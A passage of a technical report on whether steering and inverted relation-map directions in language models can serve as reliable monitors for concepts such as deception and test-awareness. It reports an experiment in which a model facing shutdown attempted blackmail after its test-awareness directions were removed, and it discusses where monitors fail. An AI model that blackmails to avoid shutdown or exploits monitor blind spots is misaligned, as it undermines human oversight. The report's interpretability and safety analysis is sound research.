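Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector v. They then added a random perpendicular vector to v, steered the model on 100 new prompts, and used a classifier to score the trait in the outputs. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated them as equivalent if d was below 0.2.

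With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. This is as small as one could expect, since chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.11 between two independent sets of 100 outputs. With 50 perpendicular vectors tried separately, the trait averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

They also compared v with the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the magnitude of d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment on Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can have equivalent effects.

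### Do these results show a large null space?

The test with random vectors is weak evidence for a null space, because it would give the same result without one. If a trait depended on a single direction t, a random unit vector would have a component of about 0.016 along t, so adding it would hardly affect the trait even if the model passed on all 4,096 dimensions perfectly. The perturbations may also have been small compared with v. They had length 1, while v is an average difference of activations and can be much longer.

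Other experiments confirm that random directions are a weak test. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that rotating activations in the plane spanned by two random directions had little or no steering effect in five of six models. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 onwards, the output was more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions, even when the random directions had the same covariance as the activations.

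Part of this resistance is nonlinear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations by increasing angles and measured the response near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, and the response grew once the angle was large enough. In six models, concept directions needed a smaller rotation to produce a response than mixtures of two concept directions. On one measure of the response, some directions were about 70 times as sensitive as others. A direction can therefore appear to have no effect at one strength but have one at a higher strength, unlike a direction in a true null space, which has no effect at any strength.

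Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a different problem. They did not compute it from J. They collected activations on 200 prompts, calculated their covariance matrix, and counted its singular values above 0.01. This gave an effective rank of 57 to 63 on Llama and 116 to 139 on Qwen, depending on the layer. But the covariance of 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, whatever the model does with them. At least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore count as inert by construction. (The percentages in the paper do not follow from its own formula. A rank of 59 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6 percent, not 94.1.)

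The covariance describes the directions in which activations varied on those prompts, while the null space of J consists of the directions that do not affect the later layers' output. One does not determine the other, as Ostrow and colleagues proved for averaged Jacobians. A concept that appears in none of the 200 prompts could have a direction with no variance but a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved a connection between the two.

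Their measurements of the output scores are evidence against a large null space, since adding a vector in the null space would leave the scores unchanged. On Qwen, adding v changed the scores by 44 to 113 units, depending on the trait. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length on top of v changed them by another 85 to 105 percent of that amount on Qwen, and by 54 to 84 percent on Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that this second change was smaller than the change from replacing v with a random vector. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 on Llama. Most of this difference is expected from geometry alone, because v + v⊥ is one length of v away from v, while a random vector of the same length as v is about √2 lengths away. A model equally sensitive in all directions would therefore give a ratio of 0.71. Llama's lower ratios are consistent with v affecting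 the output more than a random vector does.

So the outputs change, but the trait classifiers do not detect the change. The same thing happened in an early steering experiment, reported in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). A random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than an anger vector did, yet the resulting text seemed no different in kind from normal.

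The cosine of −0.54 between v and the principal component needs careful interpretation because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The same method could equally have returned a vector with a cosine of +0.54. If v makes text more positive, a vector pointing partly the other way would normally make it more negative. It could have the same effect as v only if its component perpendicular to v more than offset this. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much, which d would not reveal because it compares the two steered outputs with each other and not with unsteered text.

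Venkatesh and Kurapath found an exception when they repeated the perpendicular test across different kinds of prompts. On prompts like those used to find the vector, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits, but d is already divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance would tend to make it smaller. Truthfulness is also the trait closest to what a safety monitor would look for.

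Their broader claim that successful steering does not identify a unique direction is still right, even without a large null space. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each at 45 degrees to an effective direction t, push equally far along t. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that directions extracted by different methods gave comparable control over whether a model refuses harmful requests.

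Non-uniqueness also arises between models, because two models can give identical next-token probabilities while representing text differently internally. *All or None* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties, including a version of relational linearity, hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. This result concerns whether a relation map exists and does not determine which direction to choose in a particular model.

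### The same steering effect, different monitor scores

The choice matters more for a monitor than for steering. Suppose the rest of the model multiplies an activation's first coordinate by 2 and ignores the second. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) to the activation then changes the output by the same amount. But a monitor that uses (1, 0) gives the activation (0, 1) a score of 0, while one that uses (1, 1) gives it a score of 1. Scaling (1, 1) to unit length reduces the second score to 0.71, so the scores still differ.

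Replacing v with v + n changes a monitor's score by n · h, where h is the activation. The condition Jn = 0 does not constrain n · h. The activation may carry a great deal of information along n that later layers do not use at that position, and a monitor that includes n will respond to all of it.

The covariance is the right thing to measure for monitors. If activations never vary along n, adding n to the direction shifts every score by the same constant, which a new threshold can correct for. Venkatesh and Kurapath's low effective ranks are therefore more informative about monitors than about steering. They suggest that many different directions would give nearly the same scores on a few hundred ordinary prompts. But those directions could still give different scores to the unusual activations a monitor is meant to catch.

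A rank-192 inverse sets the 3,904 undetermined components to zero. The monitor then ignores those directions, so they cannot cause false alarms, but it also misses any part of the concept that lies there. Data from the truncated map cannot reveal such a part, but labelled activations can, because they contain all 4,096 components.

### What concept does the direction stand for?

A direction that is stable and scores well may still not represent the concept it is labeled with. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ and colleagues applied the map for each of 79 relations to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured one specific relation should have failed on all the others.

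Many maps also worked on other relations, and these relations fell into groups. Maps whose objects are countries, such as those for landmarks and for the languages spoken in a country, could often replace one another. The maps that link occupations, university degrees and character traits to a stereotypical gender could too, scoring around 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Between groups with nothing in common, the scores were zero. The pattern was similar on GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as country or gender, rather than specific relations.

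The evidence is stronger for countries than for gender. The gender relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5, and 0.65 is not far above that. The zeros between groups are also less informative than they look, since a map that outputs countries can't be right when the answer is "woman". But the conclusion agrees with Rohweder and colleagues, who swapped the matrices for capitals and largest cities and found that the map still gave capitals.

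Some groups of maps have little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "brightest" begins with the same token as "bright". Another group contained maps that mostly copy part of the subject, such as the map from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after.

Christ and colleagues tested the maps only in the forward direction. Two maps that give the same answers could have different inverses, because small singular values hardly affect the answers. If the strongest input directions of a city-to-country map mostly carry information about countries in general, the projection P will keep that information and remove much of what is specific to location. The direction labelled "located in France" would then represent something closer to "associated with France", plus the part shared by all cities. It might respond to camembert or to a person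 called Pierre. Scoring French foods, people and companies along with French cities would test this.

It is hard to predict which relations share a property. Christ and colleagues expected all their gender relations to form one group, but they split into two, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, authors and athletes. They also expected a group for age, with relations such as sheep to lamb and occupation to typical age, but none of those maps worked on the other relations in the group. When they trained a model to produce maps for relations it had not seen, it succeeded on their general dataset only where the new relation was so close to a known one that the two maps were practically interchangeable.

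A team that wants to detect deception using a map estimated on harmless cases faces one main uncertainty, which is whether those cases share a property with the lies it wants to detect. White lies in stories and a model's lies to its developers might share one, as landmarks and languages do, or they might be as unrelated as lambs and interns. Before inverting the map, the team could test it on a different kind of lie from the one used to estimate it. If the map fails, the team has a good reason to stop. If it works, the team learns only that the two kinds of lie share some property, which might be falsehood, fiction or an apologetic tone.

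## Directions for detecting a concept and directions for producing it

Suppose that the relation map from cities to countries is accurate, that its inverse is stable, and that nothing important lies in the null space. The case for using an inverted direction as a monitor then has four steps:

1. The relation map describes how the model gets from "Paris" to "France".
2. The inverse, applied to the activation for "France", therefore recovers how a city's activation represents "located in France".
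3. Editing an activation along the recovered direction changes the model's answer, which confirms that the direction is right.
4. The dot product of a new activation with this direction therefore shows whether the concept is present.

The fourth step doesn't follow. An edit succeeds if it moves the activation far enough in a way that later layers respond to. A successful edit shows that the vector is a good writing direction, one that produces the concept when added to an activation. But a monitor needs a good reading direction, one whose dot product with an activation is reliably higher when the concept is present. That also depends on everything else that makes the dot product vary, which a successful edit doesn't measure.

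### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier can give a large weight to a sensor that doesn't detect the brain process under study, because the sensor records noise that also reaches the other sensors and the classifier uses it to subtract that noise. They called the classifier's weights a filter, and the way the process shows up across the sensors a pattern. In a language model, a reading direction is a filter and a writing direction is a pattern.

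The best filter has a simple formula if activations with and without the concept both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix C. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Let Δs be the difference between the two means. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities at an activation h is then

h · C⁻¹Δs + a constant.

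No detector can do better than a threshold on this ratio, so the best reading direction is C⁻¹Δs. The natural writing direction is Δs, because adding it turns the average activation without the concept into the average activation with it. The two directions are the same only if Δs is an eigenvector of C, meaning that it lies along one of the principal axes of the noise. This is always true when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

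For example, suppose deception raises an activation's first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δs = (1, 0). Both coordinates also vary with the text's emotional tone. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then C has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and C⁻¹Δs points along (1, −0.9). The second coordinate can't detect deception on its own, but it varies with tone, so the filter uses it to subtract tone's effect from the first.

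The best reading direction is 42 degrees from the writing direction. At a threshold that allows 1 percent false alarms, a monitor catches 9 percent of deceptive activations using the writing direction and 49 percent using the reading direction. However, the reading direction, (1, −0.9), is a poor choice for editing activations. Adding it would produce deception, but it would also raise the first coordinate while lowering the second, a combination that rarely occurs naturally.

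### Turning an inverted direction into a filter

An inverted direction estimates a pattern. If the map is exact, the direction is the average activation for French cities, restricted to the input directions that the inverse keeps. Its formula doesn't correct for correlated noise.

In the main comparison by Chanin and colleagues, the inverted direction nevertheless classified cities better than a support vector machine, which is a filter. This is probably because a filter takes more data to estimate. A handful of French cities is too few to estimate how 4,096 coordinates vary together, and a well-estimated pattern can classify better than a poorly estimated filter. The result supports using inverted directions when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that they are the best directions for detecting a concept.

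The causality scores from the same comparison seem to contradict the theory, because averaged inputs, the simplest kind of pattern, produced the worst edits. But the scores may partly reflect the length of the edits. Each edit was the difference between two unit-length directions, scaled by a step size that was fixed for each model. The averages for France and China have a large part in common, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the common part is four times as long as each country's own part, and all these parts are perpendicular, the edit is only about a quarter as long as it would be without the common part.

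One could turn an inverted direction v into a filter by computing C⁻¹v, though this is a suggestion of this report and not a published method. It could be useful for safety because C can be estimated from ordinary text, without dangerous examples, provided that activations on dangerous examples vary in roughly the same way as those on ordinary text.

However, C⁻¹ is another ill-conditioned inverse. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer activations than there are dimensions has no inverse at all. With more data the inverse exists, but it magnifies any error in v along directions where activations hardly vary. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces C⁻¹v with

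(C + λI)⁻¹v.

With λ = 0, this is the full filter. As λ grows, the result turns back towards v. The table applies it to the deception example. The last column shows how the monitor would do with the same thresholds on a new kind of text in which the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

| Reading direction | Caught at 1% false alarms | False alarms if the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.90), no shrinkage | 49% | 23% |
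| (1, −0.82), λ = 0.1 | 47% | 21% |
| (1, −0.45), λ = 1 | 23% | 9% |
| (1, 0), the writing direction | 9% | 1% |

A filter is better than a pattern only when the noise is similar to the noise in the data used to estimate C. A monitor that will be used on unfamiliar text therefore needs more shrinkage than the amount that works best in testing.

### The inverse and the transpose

The inverse is not the only way to carry a direction from the relation map's output back to its input. One can also use the transpose Wᵀ. Let Δo be a direction in the output that stands for France, such as the difference between the object activations for "France" and "China". The two routes give

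W†Δo = the sum of (uᵢ · Δo / σᵢ) vᵢ

WᵀΔo = the sum of σᵢ (uᵢ · Δo) vᵢ.

The inverse gives the shortest edit that changes the map's output by Δo, or by as close to Δo as the map allows. The meaning of the transpose follows from the identity

Δo · (Ws + b) = (WᵀΔo) · s + Δo · b.

The dot product of WᵀΔo with a subject's activation measures, up to a constant, how far the map's output extends along Δo. A step along WᵀΔo also increases this quantity more than any other step of the same length. The transpose and the inverse of W give the same direction if all the singular values of W are equal, as they are for the rotations in Paccanaro and Hinton's early work.

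Because the transpose multiplies by the singular values, small ones cannot magnify an error. In the earlier example with singular values 2 and 0.02, the plain inverse returned a direction 39 degrees from the true concept (1, 0.2). The transpose, applied to the same output, is 11 degrees off, but it is 79 degrees off for the concept (0.2, 1), which lies mostly in the weak direction. Rank-1 truncation gives the same errors, which is expected because the transpose acts as a damped inverse with maximal damping. As α grows, the damped inverse (WᵀW + α²I)⁻¹Wᵀ approaches Wᵀ divided by α², which gives the same direction as Wᵀ.

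Whether this bias matters depends on the monitor's purpose. The transpose suits a monitor that should warn when the model is about to answer "France", because it weights each direction by its effect on the answer. It may miss information that the model represents but does not use in its answer. It also ignores correlated noise, unless the Jacobians used to compute W happen to account for it. Chanin and colleagues did not test transposed directions, although doing so would take almost no extra computation once W is available for the inverse.

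### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the transpose to compute a vector for every token in a model's vocabulary. They average the Jacobian from a middle layer to the end of the model, as Hernandez and colleagues did, but over 1,000 ordinary texts instead of a few examples of one relation. The average, a matrix J, also includes effects on later token positions. The model scores each possible next token with an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row w per token. The token's vector is the corresponding row of W_U J, which equals Jᵀw. Its dot product with an activation estimates how strongly the activation inclines the model to say that token, now or later.

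The researchers use the same vectors to detect concepts in a model's activations and to insert them. For example, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time.

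In another experiment, they estimated a vector for each concept by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. But when they rescaled both parts to the same length and used them to change which item the model said it was thinking of, the lens-vector part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Most of what distinguishes activations about a concept may therefore be useful for detecting the concept but nearly useless for making the model produce it.

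### Detecting awareness of being tested

The lens result most relevant to safety is about models that recognize a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such tokens from the activations, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

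Removing the directions for "fake" and "scenario" makes the model less likely to write these words, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently afterward. The rise in blackmail shows that removing the directions changes the model's behavior, but not how well the directions would detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down.

The researchers tested detection separately on Claude Opus 4.6. Their score was the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation", minus its average for 100 unrelated words. The subtraction removes shifts that affect all words alike, which would otherwise disturb a fixed threshold. They compared the score with the flags from a second tool, which translates activations into text. That tool had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing hidden awareness of a test. The score separated flagged from unflagged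 positions with an AUC of 0.853.

That is well above chance but not enough for an alarm on its own. If the scores in both groups were Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about a fifth of the flagged positions. Across all 94,000 positions, it would produce about 40 correct alarms and 940 false ones. The labels also come from another interpretability tool, which can be wrong.

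As expected, rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, significantly on eight. However, only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can also miss information that the model uses automatically. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens until a question required them. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. They warn that the lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way.

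### Why the transpose can act as a filter

A theorem connects the lens to Haufe's filters. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the activations h are Gaussian, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output y:

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

Transposing this gives the token vector

Jᵀw = Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, y)w.

Here Cov(h, y)w describes how activations vary with the token's score, so it is a pattern, and the inverse covariance turns it into a filter. Under this assumption, the lens therefore corrects for correlated noise without inverting a covariance matrix, because the derivatives already give the result.

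Gurnee and colleagues use a similar argument to extend the lens to words with several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, they average the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, subtract the overall mean, and multiply by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. This is the shrunken filter from the deception example. The extended lens worked about as well as the original on single-token words and much better on multi-token words. But it sometimes showed the model's final answer instead of the intermediate step, and a few words ranked highly on many texts where they were irrelevant.

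Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias and find that in Qwen3-8B it is largest in the early layers, where the lens also fails. The theorem therefore plausibly explains why the lens works in later layers, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular token vector is a good filter.

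Ostrow and colleagues also explain that averaging makes the lens give more weight to directions with a large effect that stays similar across token positions and contexts. They confirmed this on four open models. If a direction's effect depends on context, it can cancel out in the average even when it is strong each time. This matters for monitoring deception, because an intention to mislead may produce different words in every conversation.

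Attempts to reproduce the lens have had mixed results. It worked on Qwen 3.6 27B with an average over only 25 texts. On two small GPT-2 models, it predicted upcoming tokens worse at nearly every layer than the logit lens, a simpler method that omits J. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that their lens predicts the next token poorly on Claude and is better at showing intermediate steps, so the GPT-2 result is less damaging than it sounds. A test on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently followed hints is more worrying for monitoring, because a detector built on the lens did not clearly beat a classifier that used only the words in the transcript.

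### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed another way to convert between reading and writing directions, and *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to languages. The reading direction γ for a concept such as "French instead of English" is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of matching French and English words. The writing direction is Σ_γ⁻¹γ, where Σ_γ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. It should raise the scores of French words without affecting unrelated concepts. The causal inner product of two concepts with reading directions γ and γ′ is γᵀΣ_γ⁻¹γ′, which should be zero if one can change either concept without changing the other.

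This rule uses the covariance of unembedding vectors. Haufe's rule seems to do the reverse, using the inverse covariance of activations to turn a writing direction into a reading direction. Comparing the formulas shows that the two rules agree if each covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the other, which one could check in any open model.

Marinov and colleagues studied 28 pairs of languages in three models. Directions for pairs with no language in common had inner products near zero, apart from overlaps that followed similarities between the languages. They caution that inner products near zero can also occur because the space has thousands of dimensions. The directions separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text well. Adding them to activations shifted the models' word probabilities but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

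### Early layers for editing, later layers for detection

The best layer for detecting a concept also differs from the best layer for producing it. Chanin and colleagues found that early layers of Llama 2 7B were better for edits and later ones were better for classification. The same trade-off appeared on GPT-J.

Directions from early layers detect a concept less accurately because the model adds facts about a city to its activation layer by layer, so an early activation may not yet contain the country. Late edits might produce a concept less well merely because they leave earlier layers unchanged, so Chanin and colleagues applied each edit at every layer. Directions from early layers still worked better. The researchers suspect that the trade-off comes from using a single pair of layers, and suggest combining directions from several.

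The role of a direction can also change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else. Removing the concept's lens vector from the earlier layers in the range where the lens works hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to say the concept when asked to name something else. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say the concept in both cases. In later layers, the vector seems to represent an intention to say the word, while in earlier layers it also seems to help the model avoid saying it.

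A safety team should therefore choose a monitor's layer by how well the monitor detects the concept there. A layer chosen by edit success could come before the model has computed the concept. The latest layer is not necessarily best either, because a detector there may respond mainly to the model's upcoming output, and when a model is being deceptive, that output differs from what it represents internally.

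## How to test whether an inverted direction is stable

Suppose two engineers each build a direction for "located in France" from the same model and the same relation, but with different cities. If their directions point different ways, at least one of them is wrong. Estimating a direction again from new prompts, or refitting it, is therefore an obvious test, but the results can agree in three senses:

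- The vector is stable if refits point nearly the same way. The measure is the angle between them.
- The ranking is stable if refits put the same activations in nearly the same order. The measure is the rank correlation between their scores.
- The accuracy is stable if refits classify new examples about equally well, whether or not they make the same mistakes.

Published work on relation maps mostly reports how much accuracy, faithfulness and causality vary. These scores can stay about the same even when the inverted direction changes a lot.

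### Stable accuracy with an unstable vector

Suppose a concept raises each of an activation's two coordinates by 2, and each coordinate also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One refit returns (1, 0) and another returns (0, 1). Both have an AUC of 0.92, and at a threshold that allows 1 percent false alarms, both catch 37 percent of the positive examples. Their accuracy is identical, but they are 90 degrees apart, and only 14 percent of the positives exceed both thresholds. (The direction halfway between them would catch 69 percent.)

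A small angle does not guarantee a stable ranking either. If activations have covariance matrix C, the correlation between the scores from two directions v and v′ is

v · Cv′ / √((v · Cv)(v′ · Cv′)).

This equals the cosine of the angle between v and v′ when activations vary equally in every direction. But if their standard deviation is 30 times as large along the second coordinate as along the first, turning (1, 0) by 6 degrees towards the second coordinate lowers the correlation to 0.3. This could happen in practice, because real activations have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. The correlation is best computed separately for positive and negative examples, because any two working detectors tend to score positives higher, which raises the correlation when the groups are combined. In the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correlation is 0.5 over an equal mix of positives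 and negatives, but zero within each group.

Lu and colleagues estimated maps for 28 relations with ridge regression and again with ordinary least squares, using the least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients. On their four models, ridge regression reduced the average size of the coefficients by 29 to 80 percent and the error in predicting new object activations by 62 to 84 percent. Yet the two methods ranked the relations by faithfulness almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. Faithfulness is therefore a poor way to detect that a matrix has changed. These results don't show how far an inverted direction would turn, since shrinking all the coefficients equally would not turn it.

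### Refit on disjoint prompts

To measure the angle, divide the prompts into two halves with no subject in common. Estimate W, b and the average object activations separately on each half, with the layer and rank fixed in advance, and compare the resulting directions. Any prompts shared between the halves would introduce the same errors into both estimates and make the directions agree more closely. The separation must include the solved examples inside each prompt. Hernandez and colleagues used the other seven training facts as solved examples in every prompt, so each of their eight Jacobians depends on all eight facts.

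The angle between two refits can be used to estimate how far each one is from the direction they have in common. This estimate is a derivation, not a published result. If the errors in the two refits are independent and equally large, in 4,096 dimensions they will usually be almost perpendicular to each other. The cosine between each refit and the common direction is then the square root of the cosine between the refits, so two refits that are 60 degrees apart are each about 45 degrees from the common direction. A direction that is 45 degrees off is not very good, even though the refits are closer together than random directions, which would be about 90 degrees apart. The common direction may also be wrong, because refitting can't reveal an error that affects both halves equally, such as the loss of part of the concept through truncation.

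Inverted directions from different refits can also agree because the directions for all countries share a part that, as earlier sections showed, represents something like a typical city. If this part is four times as long as the part specific to France, two refits will be only 20 degrees apart even when their French parts are perpendicular. The angle between refits for France should therefore be much smaller than the angle between France and China within one refit. Alternatively, one can invert the difference between the average object activation for France and the average for all countries, which cancels the constant b and most of the shared part.

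Both halves should contain the same mix of objects, because the mix can affect the result. Rohweder and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to predict what a model will say about a person, after subtracting the activations of eight reference people. For French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 among the predicted words when none of the reference people were French speakers, and 665 when all of them were. For speakers of other languages, the French reference group gave the best results. If one half of the prompts had mostly French cities and the other mostly Chinese ones, the directions could differ for the same reason.

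If the angle is large, a team can find the source of the instability by repeating the comparison with only the map changed, and then with only the object activations changed. A team with only three dangerous examples can still do both, by estimating the map on two disjoint sets of harmless prompts, and then leaving out one dangerous example at a time to see how much the direction depends on each one.

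Existing experiments are close to this test but did not measure the angle. Hernandez and colleagues repeated each estimate 24 times with different random sets of eight examples. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the wording of the prompt. GPT-J knew the sport of about 240 athletes, so chance differences between test sets would explain very little of this variation, and the choice of the eight examples must matter. Causality varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.03, as expected if the model corrects rough edits. The random sets could overlap. With 24 countries in the dataset, two sets of eight share between two and three countries on average, but sets drawn from the 318 athletes hardly overlap. The code is public, so computing angles for the athlete relation should be easy.

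The accuracy that Chanin and colleagues reported varied by only 0.01 across five random splits. But this is an average over nearly 40 relations, so the accuracy for each relation could vary independently by 0.06 and the average would still vary by only 0.01. Each split also put half of the data in the training set, so any two training sets shared about half of their examples.

Rohweder and colleagues ran the most repetitions but varied only part of the map. They held the matrix term fixed and estimated the constant term, b, from 500 random sets of eight subjects. The map for capitals got between 10 and 14 of 22 countries right, and the map for athletes' sports got between 21 and 23 of 24. The constant term is evidently stable enough for predicting objects. But an error in b along an output direction with a small singular value could still rotate the inverted direction, even if it is harmless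 for prediction.

None of these studies appears to report the angle between refits. The evidence that inverted directions are stable is therefore evidence about scores.

### Add noise and vary the rank

Refitting changes several things at once, so a separate test adds noise only to the object activations to measure how much the inverse magnifies output error. The noise should match the size and shape of the real output error, measured on held-out prompts as for the discrepancy principle. Drawing whole error vectors at random from these measurements preserves that shape, whereas adding equal noise to every coordinate would not. If the direction for France averages ten prompts, each trial should average ten error vectors. Because the inverse is linear, each trial only adds W†e to the recovered vector, where e is that trial's error vector or average. This takes almost no compute, since the model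 doesn't have to run again.

In the two-dimensional example with singular values 2 and 0.02, the plain inverse returned (1.005, 1.2). Adding an error of 0.02 to the weak component of the output turns this vector by 15 degrees, and subtracting 0.02 turns it by 39 degrees, so the test correctly flags it as unstable. The direction from the rank-1 inverse never changes, so it passes the test even for the concept on which it was 79 degrees off.

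Varying the rank helps to reveal this. If the direction changes a lot whenever the rank does, it depends on an arbitrary choice. Ideally there is a plateau, a wide range of ranks over which the direction hardly turns. One can find it without computing any angles. Raising the rank from k to m adds components that are perpendicular to those already present, so the cosine between the two answers is

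‖x_k‖ / ‖x_m‖,

where x_k is the rank-k answer before scaling to unit length. (This too is derived here.) If the answer grows by 15 percent between rank 128 and rank 256, it turns by about 30 degrees. A plot of the length against the rank therefore contains all the angles. As with refits, it is better to plot the part specific to France, since a long shared part would hide changes in it.

A direction that stays stable across a range of ranks may still be wrong, because the concept may have a component in the weak directions beyond that range. If no such range exists, the choice of rank largely determines the direction. The published rank sweeps plot accuracy, causality and faithfulness, which could all stay level while the direction changes.

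### Change the wording and the layer

A monitor has to work on text that looks nothing like "Paris is located in the country of", so the direction shouldn't depend on that wording. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on anything that comes later. If the text before "Paris" stays the same, changing "is located in the country of" to "is a city in" changes W, b and the object's activation, but not the subject's. The inverse is supposed to recover a property of the subject's activation, so if the two wordings give different directions, the method is at fault. But changing the text before the subject may change how the model represents the city, so the right direction may also change.

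Hernandez and colleagues tried several wordings for four relations, estimating a new map for each.

| Relation | Wordings | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| country → capital | 4 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| athlete → sport | 3 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.90 |
| person → occupation | 3 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.55–0.58 |
| adjective → superlative | 2 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.96–0.97 |

The scores barely change across wordings, so the method works about equally well for each. The maps could still differ, and so could the directions their inverses return.

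The probing experiments by Valer and colleagues have a similar limitation. They asked two models whether a statement was true, with the answer options "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No", and trained a new probe for each wording to predict the model's answer from its activation on the statement alone. In the middle layers, the F1 score stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.90 and 0.92 on Gemma-2-2B, though it varied more in Gemma's earlier layers. The differences were larger when they asked which language a sentence was in and translated that question. On Gemma, the score was 0.62 with the question in English, 0.65 in Chinese and 0.51 in Italian or Spanish. A linear probe can therefore find the answer under most wordings, but because each wording had its own probe, the experiments don't show whether one probe would work for all of them.

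Estimating a direction or map in one prompt format and testing it in another gives better evidence of stability. Chanin and colleagues estimated their directions from prompts with four solved examples and tested them on prompts with none, so their accuracy of 0.81 was measured across a change of format. Hernandez and colleagues found that maps estimated with solved examples were about as faithful when the subject's activation came from a prompt containing only the subject. These results are encouraging, but all of the prompts are short and mention the subject alone or in a simple statement, whereas a monitor might need to detect the same subject in a long email or computer code.

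Function vectors, a related method, are directions computed from the outputs of attention heads that make a model perform a task when added to an activation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different input formats, even though both can affect the model's behaviour as intended. Inverted directions may do better, because they concern the subject's activation rather than the task. But the finding makes it hard to assume that a direction is independent of format just because edits along it succeed.

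Another check is to compare a concept's direction across neighbouring layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the direction should usually turn gradually from one layer to the next. A sudden turn suggests noise, or a layer at which the relation map stops working. On GPT-J, for example, Hernandez and colleagues found that the map from athletes to sports was faithful for subject activations from layers 7 to 17, and that faithfulness then dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport came right after the athlete's name. The range of usable layers therefore depends on the prompt format, and directions should be compared only within that range. The range also depends on the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers of OLMo-3-7B and got the highest faithfulness at layer 17 for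 15 of 28 relations, while the best layers for the other 13 were spread over the remaining five.

### Run the inversion on a meaningless object

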